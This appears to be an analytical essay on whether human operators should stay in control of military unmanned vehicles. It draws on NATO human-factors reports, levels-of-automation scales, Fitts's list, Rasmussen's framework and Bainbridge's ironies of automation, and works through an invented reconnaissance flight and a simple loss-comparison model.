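# Human adaptability as a reason to keep operators in control of military unmanned vehicles

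## The claim and the systems it concerns

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with nobody aboard. Armed forces use them mostly for reconnaissance, and increasingly for attack and supply. One argument for keeping a person in control comes from human-factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment. They argue that the vehicle needs an operator, who steers it, supervises it or assigns it tasks from elsewhere, because people, unlike automation, adapt when something goes wrong during a mission.

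Robert Taylor of the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) put the argument in three parts in a 2006 NATO paper. The operator adapts to constraints that arise from the system's design, creates tolerance of environmental variability during the mission, and adapts when the mission changes.

Taylor wrote this about manned vehicles, and about what their operators "currently" do. A pilot in a cockpit feels the aircraft shake and can look out of the window, while a soldier at a console thirty kilometres away has a video picture and some numbers. The word "currently" limits the statement to the division of labour in 2006 and leaves open what later machines might manage. Anyone who wants to use it as a reason for keeping remote operators also has to show that people keep this ability when they move from the cockpit to the console, and that the vehicle cannot supply it alone. Taylor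 himself doubted how well people adapt once their job is to supervise.

### One flight, three adjustments

Suppose a small unmanned aircraft takes off on a routine flight to photograph a road bridge. Planners have loaded its route and height, and a soldier in a ground station watches the picture from a camera under the aircraft.

The commander wants to know whether the bridge's supports are sound. From the planned route, the camera shows only the roadway, and its mount cannot tilt far enough towards the horizon to see beneath it. This is a design constraint, a limit built into the vehicle, its software or its control station, and the operator cannot change the mount in flight. So the operator leaves the route, descends, and flies past one side of the bridge while banking away from it, which tips the vehicle's belly and camera towards the supports.

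Then a crosswind picks up that was not forecast. The autopilot turns the nose slightly into the wind and holds the line over the ground. This is also an adjustment, which engineers foresaw and built in. But the aircraft now covers the ground more slowly, and the battery may not last the two remaining legs. The operator notices the shrinking battery margin and cuts the last leg. Wind is a form of environmental variability, which means changes outside the vehicle that its designers could not specify in advance. Other forms include terrain, jamming, enemy action and other weather. "Tolerance" is a good word for the operator's contribution here, since the mission can continue under a condition that the plan left out.

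Ten minutes later, headquarters calls to say the bridge no longer matters. A column of trucks has left a town to the north, and the commander wants to know how many there are and which way they are heading. The purpose of the flight has changed, though the aircraft and the weather are still fine. The operator has to work out which road to search, how low to fly to count the trucks, and whether the battery has enough charge for the new task.

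All of this is on-line adaptation. After landing, engineers can fit a better camera mount and planners can allow a larger reserve for wind. These changes are also adaptation in an ordinary sense, but they come too late for this flight. Taylor's claim is about the time when only someone or something already involved in the mission can respond.

### The NATO task group and the "uninhabited" vehicle

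Taylor also belonged to HFM-078, the NATO research task group on the human factors of unmanned vehicles, which gave this argument an official setting. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006) contains the introduction and conclusions of the group's final report. The group wanted to find out how unmanned vehicles could let the same number of people do more. Its topics included the ratio of operators to vehicles, flexible levels of automation, teamwork between manned and unmanned vehicles, and control stations that help the operator. One example in the introduction is a move from three operators running one vehicle to one operator running three.

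The group preferred "uninhabited" to "unmanned" in recognition of the women and men who serve, so older NATO texts speak of "uninhabited military vehicles". It held that there are "no truly uninhabited systems", because operators will always be in the loop "in some fashion". Although the aircraft is empty, the system includes the people who plan the route, watch the flight, hand control from one station to another and interpret the pictures. Draper and colleagues particularly stressed the last job, arguing that reconnaissance information is incomplete and uncertain, and that computers could not grasp what it meant or judge what would follow from acting on it.

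The claim was a premise of the group's work more than a result. It appears at the very start of the introduction, as the reason to study human factors at all. "In some fashion" could describe both a pilot with a joystick and an officer who approves a plan before take-off, and only the pilot could have saved the photographs of the bridge. The premise therefore settles very little about how closely an operator needs to be involved. The group's objective also worked against close involvement, since a person looking after three aircraft has less attention for each.

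NATO continued this work through a successor group, HFM-170. Draper and van Breda (2012) explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the group's report, that HFM-170 drew directly on the HFM-078 review and concentrated on the supervision of highly automated vehicles.

A similar claim appeared in the United States, but for a different reason. In one passage, the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a workshop summary, recalls that early robotics researchers were struggling against nature and could aspire to complete autonomy. A military robot also faces an intelligent adversary, who makes prediction harder, so the passage calls it essential to retain human operators in the control loop. This extends the claim from manned vehicles to robots, which Taylor's sentence did not do. It also strengthens the part about the environment, because an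 enemy, unlike a crosswind, may study an aircraft's habits and adapt to defeat them. But expecting surprises is not evidence that a person at a console copes with them better than software does.

### Performance, law and morality

The argument from adaptability is about whether the mission succeeds, and it is separate from the arguments that a person must answer for the use of force. Draper and colleagues put the two under separate headings in their conclusions, one on human authority and responsibility and the other on the operator's role in highly automated systems. They also quoted Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who rejected robotic warfare on legal and moral grounds "even though technology will allow it". His kind of objection would hold even if vehicles adapted perfectly, whereas the adaptability argument would fail. But the adaptability argument also covers cases that his objection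 does not, such as an unarmed aircraft photographing a bridge. The two kinds of argument overlap under the authority heading, where the group concluded that targeting decisions need experienced human judgement partly because opponents hide among civilians and invent new deceptions, which somebody has to see through and counter. This reason is about adapting to an enemy, so it can be tested in the same ways as the rest of the argument about mission success.

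### Three loops, and where the person sits

What an operator can adjust depends on which part of the vehicle's control the operator handles. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, described the control of an unmanned aircraft as three nested control loops. A control loop repeatedly measures what is happening, compares it with what should be happening, and corrects the difference.

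The innermost loop is motion control, which keeps the aircraft stable. On the bridge flight, it levels the wings after a gust. The next loop out is navigation, which takes the aircraft from one waypoint to the next, gets it there on time and keeps it out of forbidden airspace. The outermost loop is managing the mission and the payload, which here is the camera. Somebody has to decide what to photograph, judge whether the picture answers the commander's question, and choose what to do if it does not. Cummings and colleagues added another loop for checking the health of the vehicle's systems, and drew it with a dashed line because a busy operator attends to it only now and then.

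Each loop depends on the one before it. If motion control fails, the aircraft falls, however good the navigation is. If navigation fails, the camera is in the wrong place. The loops also require different abilities from a person. Flying stably by hand takes skill practised until it is automatic, whereas mission management takes judgement, experience and abstract reasoning, which in 2007 Cummings and colleagues thought automation in general could not perform.

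An operator who flies by hand works in the innermost loop and has little attention left for the other two. The same paper links numerous crashes of the Predator, an American drone with a crew of two, to operators who were overloaded or focused on the wrong loop. An autopilot lets the operator concentrate on the outer loops. Software handled motion control in every study of one person controlling several vehicles that Cummings and colleagues compared. Operators who still did either navigation or mission management without help could control only one or two aircraft. The limit rose to eight in one study and twelve in another when navigation was fully automatic, though the twelve were cruise missiles on one-way flights, which leave a person little time to do more than set goals. All of these figures come from simulators.

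Taylor's three kinds of adaptation involve different control loops. A change of orders affects the outermost loop. The crosswind affects the innermost, where the autopilot absorbs most of it, leaving a problem of route and battery. An operator can therefore do much of the adapting that the argument describes without touching a joystick, and "keeping the operator in control" need not mean flying by hand. The camera problem is harder to handle this way, because banking the aircraft to tip its belly towards the bridge requires the operator to intervene in the innermost loop for a few seconds. If the control station accepts only waypoints, the operator may think of the manoeuvre but be unable to perform it, so the station's design limits the operator's adaptability as well as the vehicle's.

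### Supervision and levels of automation

Most of the argument concerns supervisory control, in which a computer runs the vehicle while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan to divide the supervisor's work into five roles that usually follow in order: planning a course of action, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening to adjust or correct it, and learning from the result. Because the learning helps the next flight, adapting during the current one depends on monitoring and intervening, then planning and instructing again if the goal has changed. An operator who hasn't noticed that the battery margin is falling will not cut the last leg of the flight, however good they are at improvising.

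The degree of supervision varies with the level of automation, which is how much of a decision the computer makes, from none to all. The usual measure is a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. The table follows Chen and colleagues' version, with some steps merged, and applies it to one decision on the invented flight, namely where to circle so that the camera sees the supports.

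| Level | What the computer does | On the bridge flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks a position and flies there |
| 2–4 | Offers every option, a few, or just one | The screen shows possible circles around the bridge |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft waits for the operator to accept a circle |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The aircraft moves after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
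| 7–9 | Acts, and informs the person to a varying degree | The operator learns of the new circle afterwards, or only on asking |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The operator has no say in the matter |

Level 5 is the clearest case of a person in the loop, because the system waits for somebody to act or approve. At level 6 the system goes ahead while somebody watches and can intervene, so the person is on the loop. Cummings and colleagues use the terms management by consent and management by exception for nearly the same distinction. HFM-078's remark that operators will always be in the loop "in some fashion" is much looser and covers both.

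A vehicle seldom has the same level of automation for every function. The aircraft over the bridge keeps itself stable at level 10 or close to it but leaves the choice of subject at level 1. Some attack drones carry terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Adjustable autonomy lets the share of work done by the automation change during a mission. The operator of the bridge flight might leave navigation to the software on the way out and take it back on arrival. High levels of automation can cause what specialists call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who only monitors loses awareness of the situation and, in time, the skill to take over.

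### Brittleness and the lost link

HFM-078 nevertheless wanted operators kept in the supervisory loop, and its main reason was brittleness. Brittle automation works well in the conditions it was designed for but fails abruptly outside them because, as Draper and colleagues explain, designers typically fix its rules in code at an early stage. They recommended high levels of automation for rigid tasks with little chance of failure, and advised against them where decisions have to change with events. On the bridge flight, software that follows waypoints works well until the order about the trucks arrives, but then it keeps flying to the bridge even though nobody needs to see it anymore.

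The operator can help the aircraft only through a radio or satellite connection. According to Draper and colleagues, delay in the signal can rule out steering by hand, and narrow bandwidth or poor sensor coverage can leave the operator with a "keyhole" view of the scene. They also thought that a remote crew with a well-designed display could know more than a crew on board, because a ground station may have more bandwidth and more sources of information than a cockpit.

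No display helps when the link is lost. Suppose the aircraft, now searching for the trucks, drops behind a ridge and the picture freezes. The operator can't see what is happening or do anything about it. The aircraft falls back on a rule that somebody wrote before take-off, perhaps to climb and fly home in a straight line, and the rule takes no account of the crosswind or the battery. Until the link returns, any adapting has to come from the vehicle. HFM-078 accepted this. Draper and colleagues wrote that a vehicle needs enough autonomy to complete its mission through jamming, within its rules of engagement. Their example of such a rule was that the vehicle may use force only if the operator has authorised it.

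## The case that operators supply what automation lacks

The case for keeping operators in control of unmanned vehicles rests on a comparison between people and machines that began in air traffic control. In 1951 ten American psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, advised the US government on a future control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman et al., 1951), they considered which jobs should go to people and which to machines. Their answer included eleven statements that engineers now call Fitts's list.

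| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and varying their procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
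| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The argument for operators rests mostly on their ability to improvise. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine's flexibility is "fixed by the amount that was built into it". A machine will try only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, whereas people in problem-solving experiments tried many. Fitts and colleagues concluded that a system that needs flexibility should probably leave people an important role, partly to guard against complete breakdown in an emergency. Judgement also helps, because an experienced controller can respond to an unprecedented emergency by drawing on similar ones, including some they have only heard about.

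Fitts and colleagues had little hard evidence for this. Their best example was automatic telephone exchanges, which had broken down completely under the flood of calls after a disaster. Informed opinion held that human switchboard operators would have connected at least some of those calls. Fitts and colleagues called it "highly problematical" to generalise from this example, and added that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

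Fitts later lost confidence in the list, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962, according to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. He had also noticed that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, engineers can in principle build a machine that performs it as well or better. A human advantage may therefore only reflect what psychologists don't yet understand. On this view, people keep their advantage in improvisation only until someone explains how they do it, or until a machine acquires the ability without such an explanation.

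Other critics reject the idea of fixed strengths altogether. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error, argued that handing a task to a computer to remove a human weakness also changes the remaining job and creates new weaknesses, often ones the designers did not expect. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of how designers have divided the work. They accept that machines have overtaken people on some entries, but found that people in highly automated systems still kept track of the bigger picture and improvised. This may be a fair description of what designers leave to people, but it isn't evidence that people do that work well.

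### Why designers cannot write every rule in advance

HFM-078's account of brittleness is a later version of the point about built-in flexibility. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) explains how brittleness arises in route-planning software. The software compares routes using only the factors that its designers thought critical and could quantify. When weather or enemy movement matters, the designers cannot list everything that might affect the outcome. The software may therefore produce a route that is best on every listed factor but impossible to use.

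When the aircraft leaves the bridge to look for trucks, a planner that saves battery sends it straight up the valley. If someone on the radio has just mentioned gunfire there, the operator can go around, but the planner may have no input for gunfire. Cummings adds that what counts as "best" changes during a mission. Under time pressure, a good enough route that is ready now can be more useful than an ideal one that arrives late or rests on a wrong assumption.

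Automation that learns from examples can be brittle, just as automation with hand-written rules can. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), a record of a workshop session on unmanned aircraft, describes Cummings showing a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it. A driver would still recognize the sign, but a computer-vision system trained on examples of signs could misclassify it as a speed-limit sign. An enemy might use tape to cause such an error deliberately.

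Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on military robotics at a Washington think tank, brought the idea into defence policy. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he wrote that machines often beat people at narrow tasks but fail outside their programmed limits, "and often badly", while human intelligence copes with ambiguity and change. He expected people to command at the mission level and leave tasks that need speed, precision or repetition to machines. He made an exception to his claim for major advances in methods such as neural networks. Those methods have advanced a great deal since 2015, so on his own terms the claim needs fresh support.

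In a passage quoted by Draper and colleagues, Air Chief Marshal Burridge said that combat needs "someone feeling the texture of what is going on in the battlespace". He also thought that winning over the local population required an emotional connection with the place. He was making a legal and moral case, but "feeling the texture" also describes a practical ability. Someone with a feel for a town may notice that the market has emptied an hour early, even if no designer thought to program that as a warning sign.

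The remark fits oddly, though, in a case for remote operators. Burridge was objecting to combat aircraft controlled "from 10 time zones away", and an officer at a console that far off feels very little texture. As a claim about performance, his view supports having people close to the fighting, and it counts against the distant console nearly as much as against the autonomous aircraft.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

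Fitts's list compares abilities one at a time, but most jobs mix several. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, provided a better tool for dividing a job. *Skills, rules, and knowledge; signals, signs, and symbols* (Rasmussen, 1983) separates three levels of behaviour to describe how people perform in both routine work and unfamiliar conditions.

Skill-based behaviour is trained movement that has become automatic. The person corrects any difference between the actual state and the intended one, as a pilot does when a wing drops. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, which Rasmussen compared to a recipe. When an engine light comes on, the pilot finds the right page of the manual and works through the steps. The hard part is choosing the page, since a single warning tone can indicate several different failures. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person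 starts from an explicit goal and forms a plan using a mental model of how the aircraft and its surroundings behave.

Cummings, who also led the work on the three control loops, added expertise as a fourth level. In her sense, people become experts by having to use their knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours. She also plotted the four levels against uncertainty, which can come from outside the system, like birds near a runway, or from inside it, like a failing sensor or an erratic operator. She gives people more of the work as uncertainty rises.

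Machines get the job of keeping flight stable by holding heading, height and speed. People struggle to concentrate for more than twenty or thirty minutes and take about half a second to respond to a signal, whereas an autopilot doesn't tire and corrects far faster. Machines also get the job of landing. Military and commercial aircraft had been landing themselves for years, more precisely and smoothly than pilots could. Both assignments depend on reliable sensors and low uncertainty. Cummings thought surgical robots did not meet these conditions in 2014, which is why a surgeon still guided them by hand.

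Machines can handle procedures if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based work, she would have software sort and filter the data and leave the reasoning to a person. For tasks that require expertise, she judged human reasoning superior, with automation as a teammate. On the invented flight, holding the line in a crosswind takes skill, and flying home after losing the link means following a rule. Working out which road to search takes knowledge. Suspecting that the trucks are decoys, because real drivers would not park so neatly, takes expertise.

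Cummings's example of knowledge at work is the airliner that lost all engine power over New York in 2009. The captain had to choose between the Hudson River and a nearby airport, and judged the river the better chance. Software helped a good deal by trimming the aircraft and calculating the ideal gliding speed, which pilots find hard to hold. Air France 447 crashed the same year, after ice in its speed sensors caused false readings. Cummings attributes that crash to pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. The two cases suggest that people at the controls do not always adapt, and both crews were aboard their aircraft, unlike the operators of unmanned vehicles.

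Cummings offers some evidence that people and software do better together. In one experiment, an operator who coached the automation of several search robots got results up to 50 per cent better than the automation alone. Her judgement that computers could not supply knowledge-based reasoning or expertise is weaker today. She wrote that it held "for now", and supported it partly with a then state-of-the-art image-recognition program that was right 15.8 per cent of the time. Whether machines can now reason about new situations is a separate dispute. The National Academies recorded that in 2018 Cummings still held that people must be in the loop wherever uncertainty is likely.

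### Finishing the design

Rasmussen and his colleague L. P. Goodstein studied the control rooms of dangerous industrial plants, where automatic systems do most of the controlling. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) treats the designer, the automatic system and the operators as a team. The designer makes many decisions years in advance and embeds them in the software and the training. But the designer cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, and so "needs a representative on site". When something rare happens, the operator completes the design for that situation.

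An operator who departs from the manual may therefore be doing the part of the designer's job that the designer could not do, rather than making a mistake. But the operator has to know why the system is designed as it is. Before overriding a safety interlock, for instance, a person needs to know what it protects against. Rasmussen and Goodstein found that control room operators are seldom told such reasons, which may be recorded only in the minutes of old project meetings or remembered only by an engineer who has moved to another post. They also thought designers should automate the response to emergencies that develop too fast or are too dangerous to leave to operators.

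Later writers shortened this to the phrase that operators "finish the design". Naikar and Elix use it in *Integrated System Design* (2016), a paper from Australia's defence science organisation that builds on the work of Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente. They argue that the worst threats to complex systems come from events that nobody anticipated. Neither designers nor workers have a ready response to these events, so the workers have to invent one. Vicente added that adaptation is also routine, because small changes in circumstances upset plans every day. He also argued that better displays alone cannot make a system adaptable, and that teams, training and automation have to support improvisation too.

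Naikar and Elix give an example from a field study of a large American fire department. A standing procedure there forbade crews to attack a fire from opposite sides, because one crew's water can drive the flames towards the other. Yet one firefighter described a fire at which opposing hoses were the main tactic. The department accepted such improvisations as long as they served its goals and were unlikely to hurt anyone. The rule made sense for most fires, but the people at this one could see that it didn't apply.

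Banking the aircraft at the bridge was a smaller workaround, and it needed a control station that allowed it. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt argued more generally that designers should provide an envelope of information and resources within which users can improvise, rather than copy existing procedures.

The idea fits drones less well than control rooms. Rasmussen and Goodstein's representative was on site, and so were the firefighters, who could see how the fire was behaving. The operator of an unmanned vehicle has to finish the design remotely, using only what the camera and instruments send back.

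### Five premises

Put together, the argument needs five premises.

1. Conditions that the designers did not provide for occur during missions.
2. Automation fails in those conditions.
3. People can improvise a response to them.
4. A remote operator keeps this ability.
5. The missions that the operator saves outnumber those that the operator's own errors lose.

Few people would dispute that unforeseen conditions occur, particularly against an enemy who is trying to cause them. How often they occur matters much more, and examples can't show that. A condition also counts as unforeseen only if the designers didn't provide for it. The crosswind at the bridge doesn't count, because the autopilot could handle it.

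Automation that can only execute rules fixed in advance will, almost by definition, fail in unforeseen conditions. This argument is weaker for software that can do more than follow such rules. There is plenty of evidence that people can improvise, including firefighters and pilots, but stories of successful workarounds do not show how often improvisation succeeds. People can fail to depart from a procedure when they should, or make things worse by departing from it.

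The claim about remote operators has by far the weakest support here. The pilots over the Hudson and the firefighters were physically present, whereas a remote operator has less information to work with, as Draper and colleagues acknowledged. At the 2018 workshop, Cummings described a limited experiment on flying an army drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow things down, though it did no worse than manual control. This is mildly reassuring about supervisory control relative to manual control, but it doesn't show how either compares with being at the scene.

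The argument fails without the last premise, which advocates seldom state. An operator who occasionally rescues a mission may also enter a wrong height, misread a display or take over when nothing is wrong, and so lose missions that the automation would have completed.

### A test for keeping the operator

Comparing lost missions makes the premises easier to judge. Suppose an armed force flies the same kind of mission many times, either with automation alone or with an operator added. Let p be the chance that a mission meets an unforeseen condition, and a the chance that the link works when that happens. Let q be the chance that the operator, with a working link, responds correctly and in time. Let e be the chance that an operator's error loses a mission that would otherwise have been routine.

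Suppose, as the argument does, that automation completes every routine mission and fails in every unforeseen condition. Then automation alone loses a share p of all missions. With an operator, the share lost is p × (1 − a × q) from unforeseen conditions that nobody rescued, plus (1 − p) × e from errors on routine missions. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Keep the operator when

p × a × q > (1 − p) × e

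The left side is the share of missions the operator saves, and the right side is the share the operator loses. The rule counts all losses equally and leaves out the cost of staffing. This simple rule is similar to expected-value methods for dividing work between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou mention one such method, by Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman from 2000.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 2 per cent of missions meet an unforeseen condition (p = 0.02), the operator handles half of those in which the link works (q = 0.5), and operator error loses one routine mission in 200 (e = 0.005). If the link works in 90 per cent of the unforeseen conditions (a = 0.9), the gain from keeping the operator is 0.009 and the loss is 0.0049, so the operator should stay. If the link works in only 30 per cent of them (a = 0.3), the gain falls to 0.003, which is less than the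 loss, so the operator should not stay.

| Per 1,000 missions (invented numbers) | Link works in 90% of unforeseen conditions | Link works in 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by automation alone | 20 | 20 |
| Saved by the operator | 9 | 3 |
| Lost through operator error | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Lost with an operator | 15.9 | 21.9 |

If the other numbers stay the same, the two sides balance when the link works in 49 per cent of the unforeseen conditions. A manufacturer would more likely quote the link's reliability over all flying time. A radio might work for 99 per cent of that time and still fail in most emergencies if enemy jamming causes them, leaving operators unable to reach the vehicle when they are most needed.

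The test also depends on how often the unexpected happens. If the link works 90 per cent of the time when needed, the operator is worth keeping as long as more than about 11 missions in 1,000 meet an unforeseen condition. Each time engineers learn from a surprise and build in a response, the case for the operator weakens, because fewer missions meet unforeseen conditions while the operator's error rate on routine flights may not fall.

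Treating all losses as equally harmful is a strong assumption. An aircraft that meets an unforeseen condition over a town may do far more harm than one that a careless command sends into a field. If each loss in an unforeseen condition did twice as much harm as a routine one, the operator would be worth keeping even with the poor link, since the gain of 0.003 would count as 0.006 against 0.0049. If the vehicle could recover on its own from some unforeseen conditions, p should include only those from which it could not.

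Giving stable flight and landing to the autopilot, as Cummings recommends, ought to lower e, because an operator who seldom touches the controls has fewer chances to ruin a routine mission. But it could also lower q, if a person who has done little for hours responds late or wrongly. Suppose, again with invented numbers and the good link, that e dropped from 0.005 to 0.001 and q from 0.5 to 0.05. The operator would then save 0.9 missions in 1,000 and lose 0.98, so automation alone would be very slightly better.

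## The case that remote supervision weakens the operator's ability to adapt

Keeping an operator is worthwhile only if that person responds correctly and in time to a good share of emergencies. The main objection to the argument from adaptability is that supervising a vehicle remotely lowers this share, and that better automation lowers it further. A vehicle that rarely fails gives its operator little practice and little reason to watch closely, so the operator is poorly prepared when it does fail.

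Some people who wanted to keep operators in control shared this worry. Taylor warned that depending on supervisory control is risky when events threaten safety. In the introduction to the HFM-078 report, a chapter that Draper and colleagues reproduce, Taylor and John Reising of the US Air Force Research Laboratory describe an operator "almost completely separated from the underlying process" as automation grows more complex.

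### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic version of this objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and therefore automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has designed as a job.

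The tasks left to the operator usually include monitoring the automation and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. Both fade without practice, which operators no longer get when the automation does the work. Something is also likely to be wrong when operators take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and they probably have neither.

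Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, and then ask a person to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". Nobody can follow each calculation as it happens, so the person monitoring the computer can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. On the invented bridge flight, the operator cannot check the hundreds of small corrections the autopilot makes in a crosswind, but can see that the aircraft is over the wrong valley. Noticing the wrong valley is closer to what Taylor meant by adaptation, so this part of Bainbridge's case weakens the argument for keeping operators in control less than it first seems to.

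Bainbridge did not want to remove the operator. She thought much depended on how fast a failure develops. An operator can handle a failure if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening, but a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

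The engineer Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later described a sharper version of the problem, which she called the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over when they must.

In the invented numbers from the test for keeping the operator, an operator with the good link saved 9 missions in 1,000 and lost about 5. Suppose engineers then improve the software, so that only 10 missions in 1,000 meet a condition it cannot handle, instead of 20. Suppose also that the operator, now out of practice, rescues only a quarter of those missions that have a working link, instead of half. The operator now saves about 2 missions and still loses about 5 through error, so the better automation has made the operator do more harm than good. The force still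 loses fewer missions than before, about 13 in 1,000 instead of 16, but it would lose only 10 without an operator. If the conundrum holds, it is a reason to stop counting on the operator's rescues, not a reason to prefer worse automation.

### Attention on long, quiet missions

Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments, which test how long people can watch for rare signals. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 work, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm should detect rare faults, but it is then unclear who will notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

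Drone crews work for much longer than half an hour. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, Predator shifts can last up to twelve hours, and a crew may spend one watching a house in case someone enters or leaves.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) simulated this kind of work by having each participant supervise several simulated vehicles (four, according to MIT News) for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes badly, and needed a person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants chose areas to search, labelled targets as friendly or hostile, and ordered attacks. The researchers filmed them and noted when they turned away to check a phone, read a book or get a snack.

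Participants were distracted for almost half the time, and their ability to keep their attention on the task declined over the four hours. The simulation required their input for 5 per cent of the time, but most found things to do in it for 11 per cent, apparently to fend off boredom. These results support Bainbridge. But participants generally reacted faster to system-generated events as the session went on, and distraction did not reliably lead to a bad score. The best performer paid attention most of the time. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent less, because he kept switching back to the screen. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

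This is decent evidence that people's attention drifts when a console is quiet, and weaker evidence that the mission suffers when it does. But the adaptability argument is mostly about problems that the system misses, and a quick response to an event that the system generates does not show that someone who looks up every few minutes would catch those problems.

Having something to do seems to help people stay attentive. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe two earlier drone simulations. In one, by Gunn and colleagues, people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a mission of about 32 minutes. In a follow-up by Parsons and colleagues, participants who detected a target could destroy the threat with a mouse click, and their detection did not decline.

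In a longer test, Wohleber et al. asked 131 psychology students to supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The drones followed their routes automatically while the students did two image tasks. They counted green diamonds among other shapes, and they checked whether software had marked the right tanks as enemy targets. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in their dimensions and gun barrels. For each image, the software recommended an answer, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change it. Its recommendations were right 60 per cent of the time for one group and 86.7 per cent for the other.

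Students who had the less reliable software judged the tanks about equally well for the first 45 minutes. Their accuracy then fell for an hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see on the map that the routes were nearly finished. The drop reached an effect size of 1.99, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Accuracy fell less, and for less time, in the group with more reliable software. In both groups, performance declined less on the easier task of counting diamonds.

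The decline came later than Mackworth's half-hour, and a burst of motivation could reverse it. The decline was also smaller with better automation, which is the opposite of what the conundrum predicts. I would not count this heavily against Endsley, because even the better software got more than one in eight recommendations wrong, and frequent mistakes give people a reason to keep checking. The conundrum concerns automation that may work for months before it fails. The students were also untrained, and nothing in the experiment required them to invent a response.

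### Knowing what is going on

An operator can be looking at the screen and still not know enough to act. Specialists call the knowledge they need situation awareness, which includes noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

Bainbridge explained why a supervisor tends to lack an up-to-date mental picture of the system. People who control a plant by hand keep such a picture, made up of predictions and decisions they expect to need later. It takes time to build, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with very little information.

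Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. Suppose ice forms on the wings during the bridge flight. The autopilot gradually raises the nose to hold the planned height, so the height on the operator's screen stays steady until the wings can no longer produce enough lift and the aircraft drops. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the need for more and more correction. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual trends like this and to make their failures obvious.

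Long drone flights add another difficulty because one crew often hands the aircraft to another. Draper and colleagues considered transfers of control among the riskiest phases of unmanned operations. They advised that, before taking control, the incoming operator know at least as much about the situation as the outgoing one, including how it is likely to develop. An operator who takes over the search for the trucks needs to know which roads have already been ruled out, and the camera picture doesn't show that.

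Findings from research on cars are more mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier studies of partly automated driving. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some found a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Drivers can also look up and see the road through the windscreen, an advantage drone operators lack.

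### Trusting the software too much or too little

Even an attentive operator may believe the software when it is wrong. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, participants answered messages while supervising a simulated system with software that diagnosed its faults. The software helped with both tasks, but about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants with the highest level of automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

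The drone simulation with the tanks produced a different error. The students accepted the software's advice on the tanks less and less often, especially when it was unreliable. Wohleber et al. had thought it likely that tired people would rely on the software more to save effort. At the start, the students accepted its answers more often than it was right, and by the end, less often than it was right. Wohleber et al. suggest that judging the advice felt like an extra task, so tired students stopped doing it, even though this hurt their results. Over-trust is therefore not the only risk, because an operator who ignores good advice can lose a mission that the automation would have completed.

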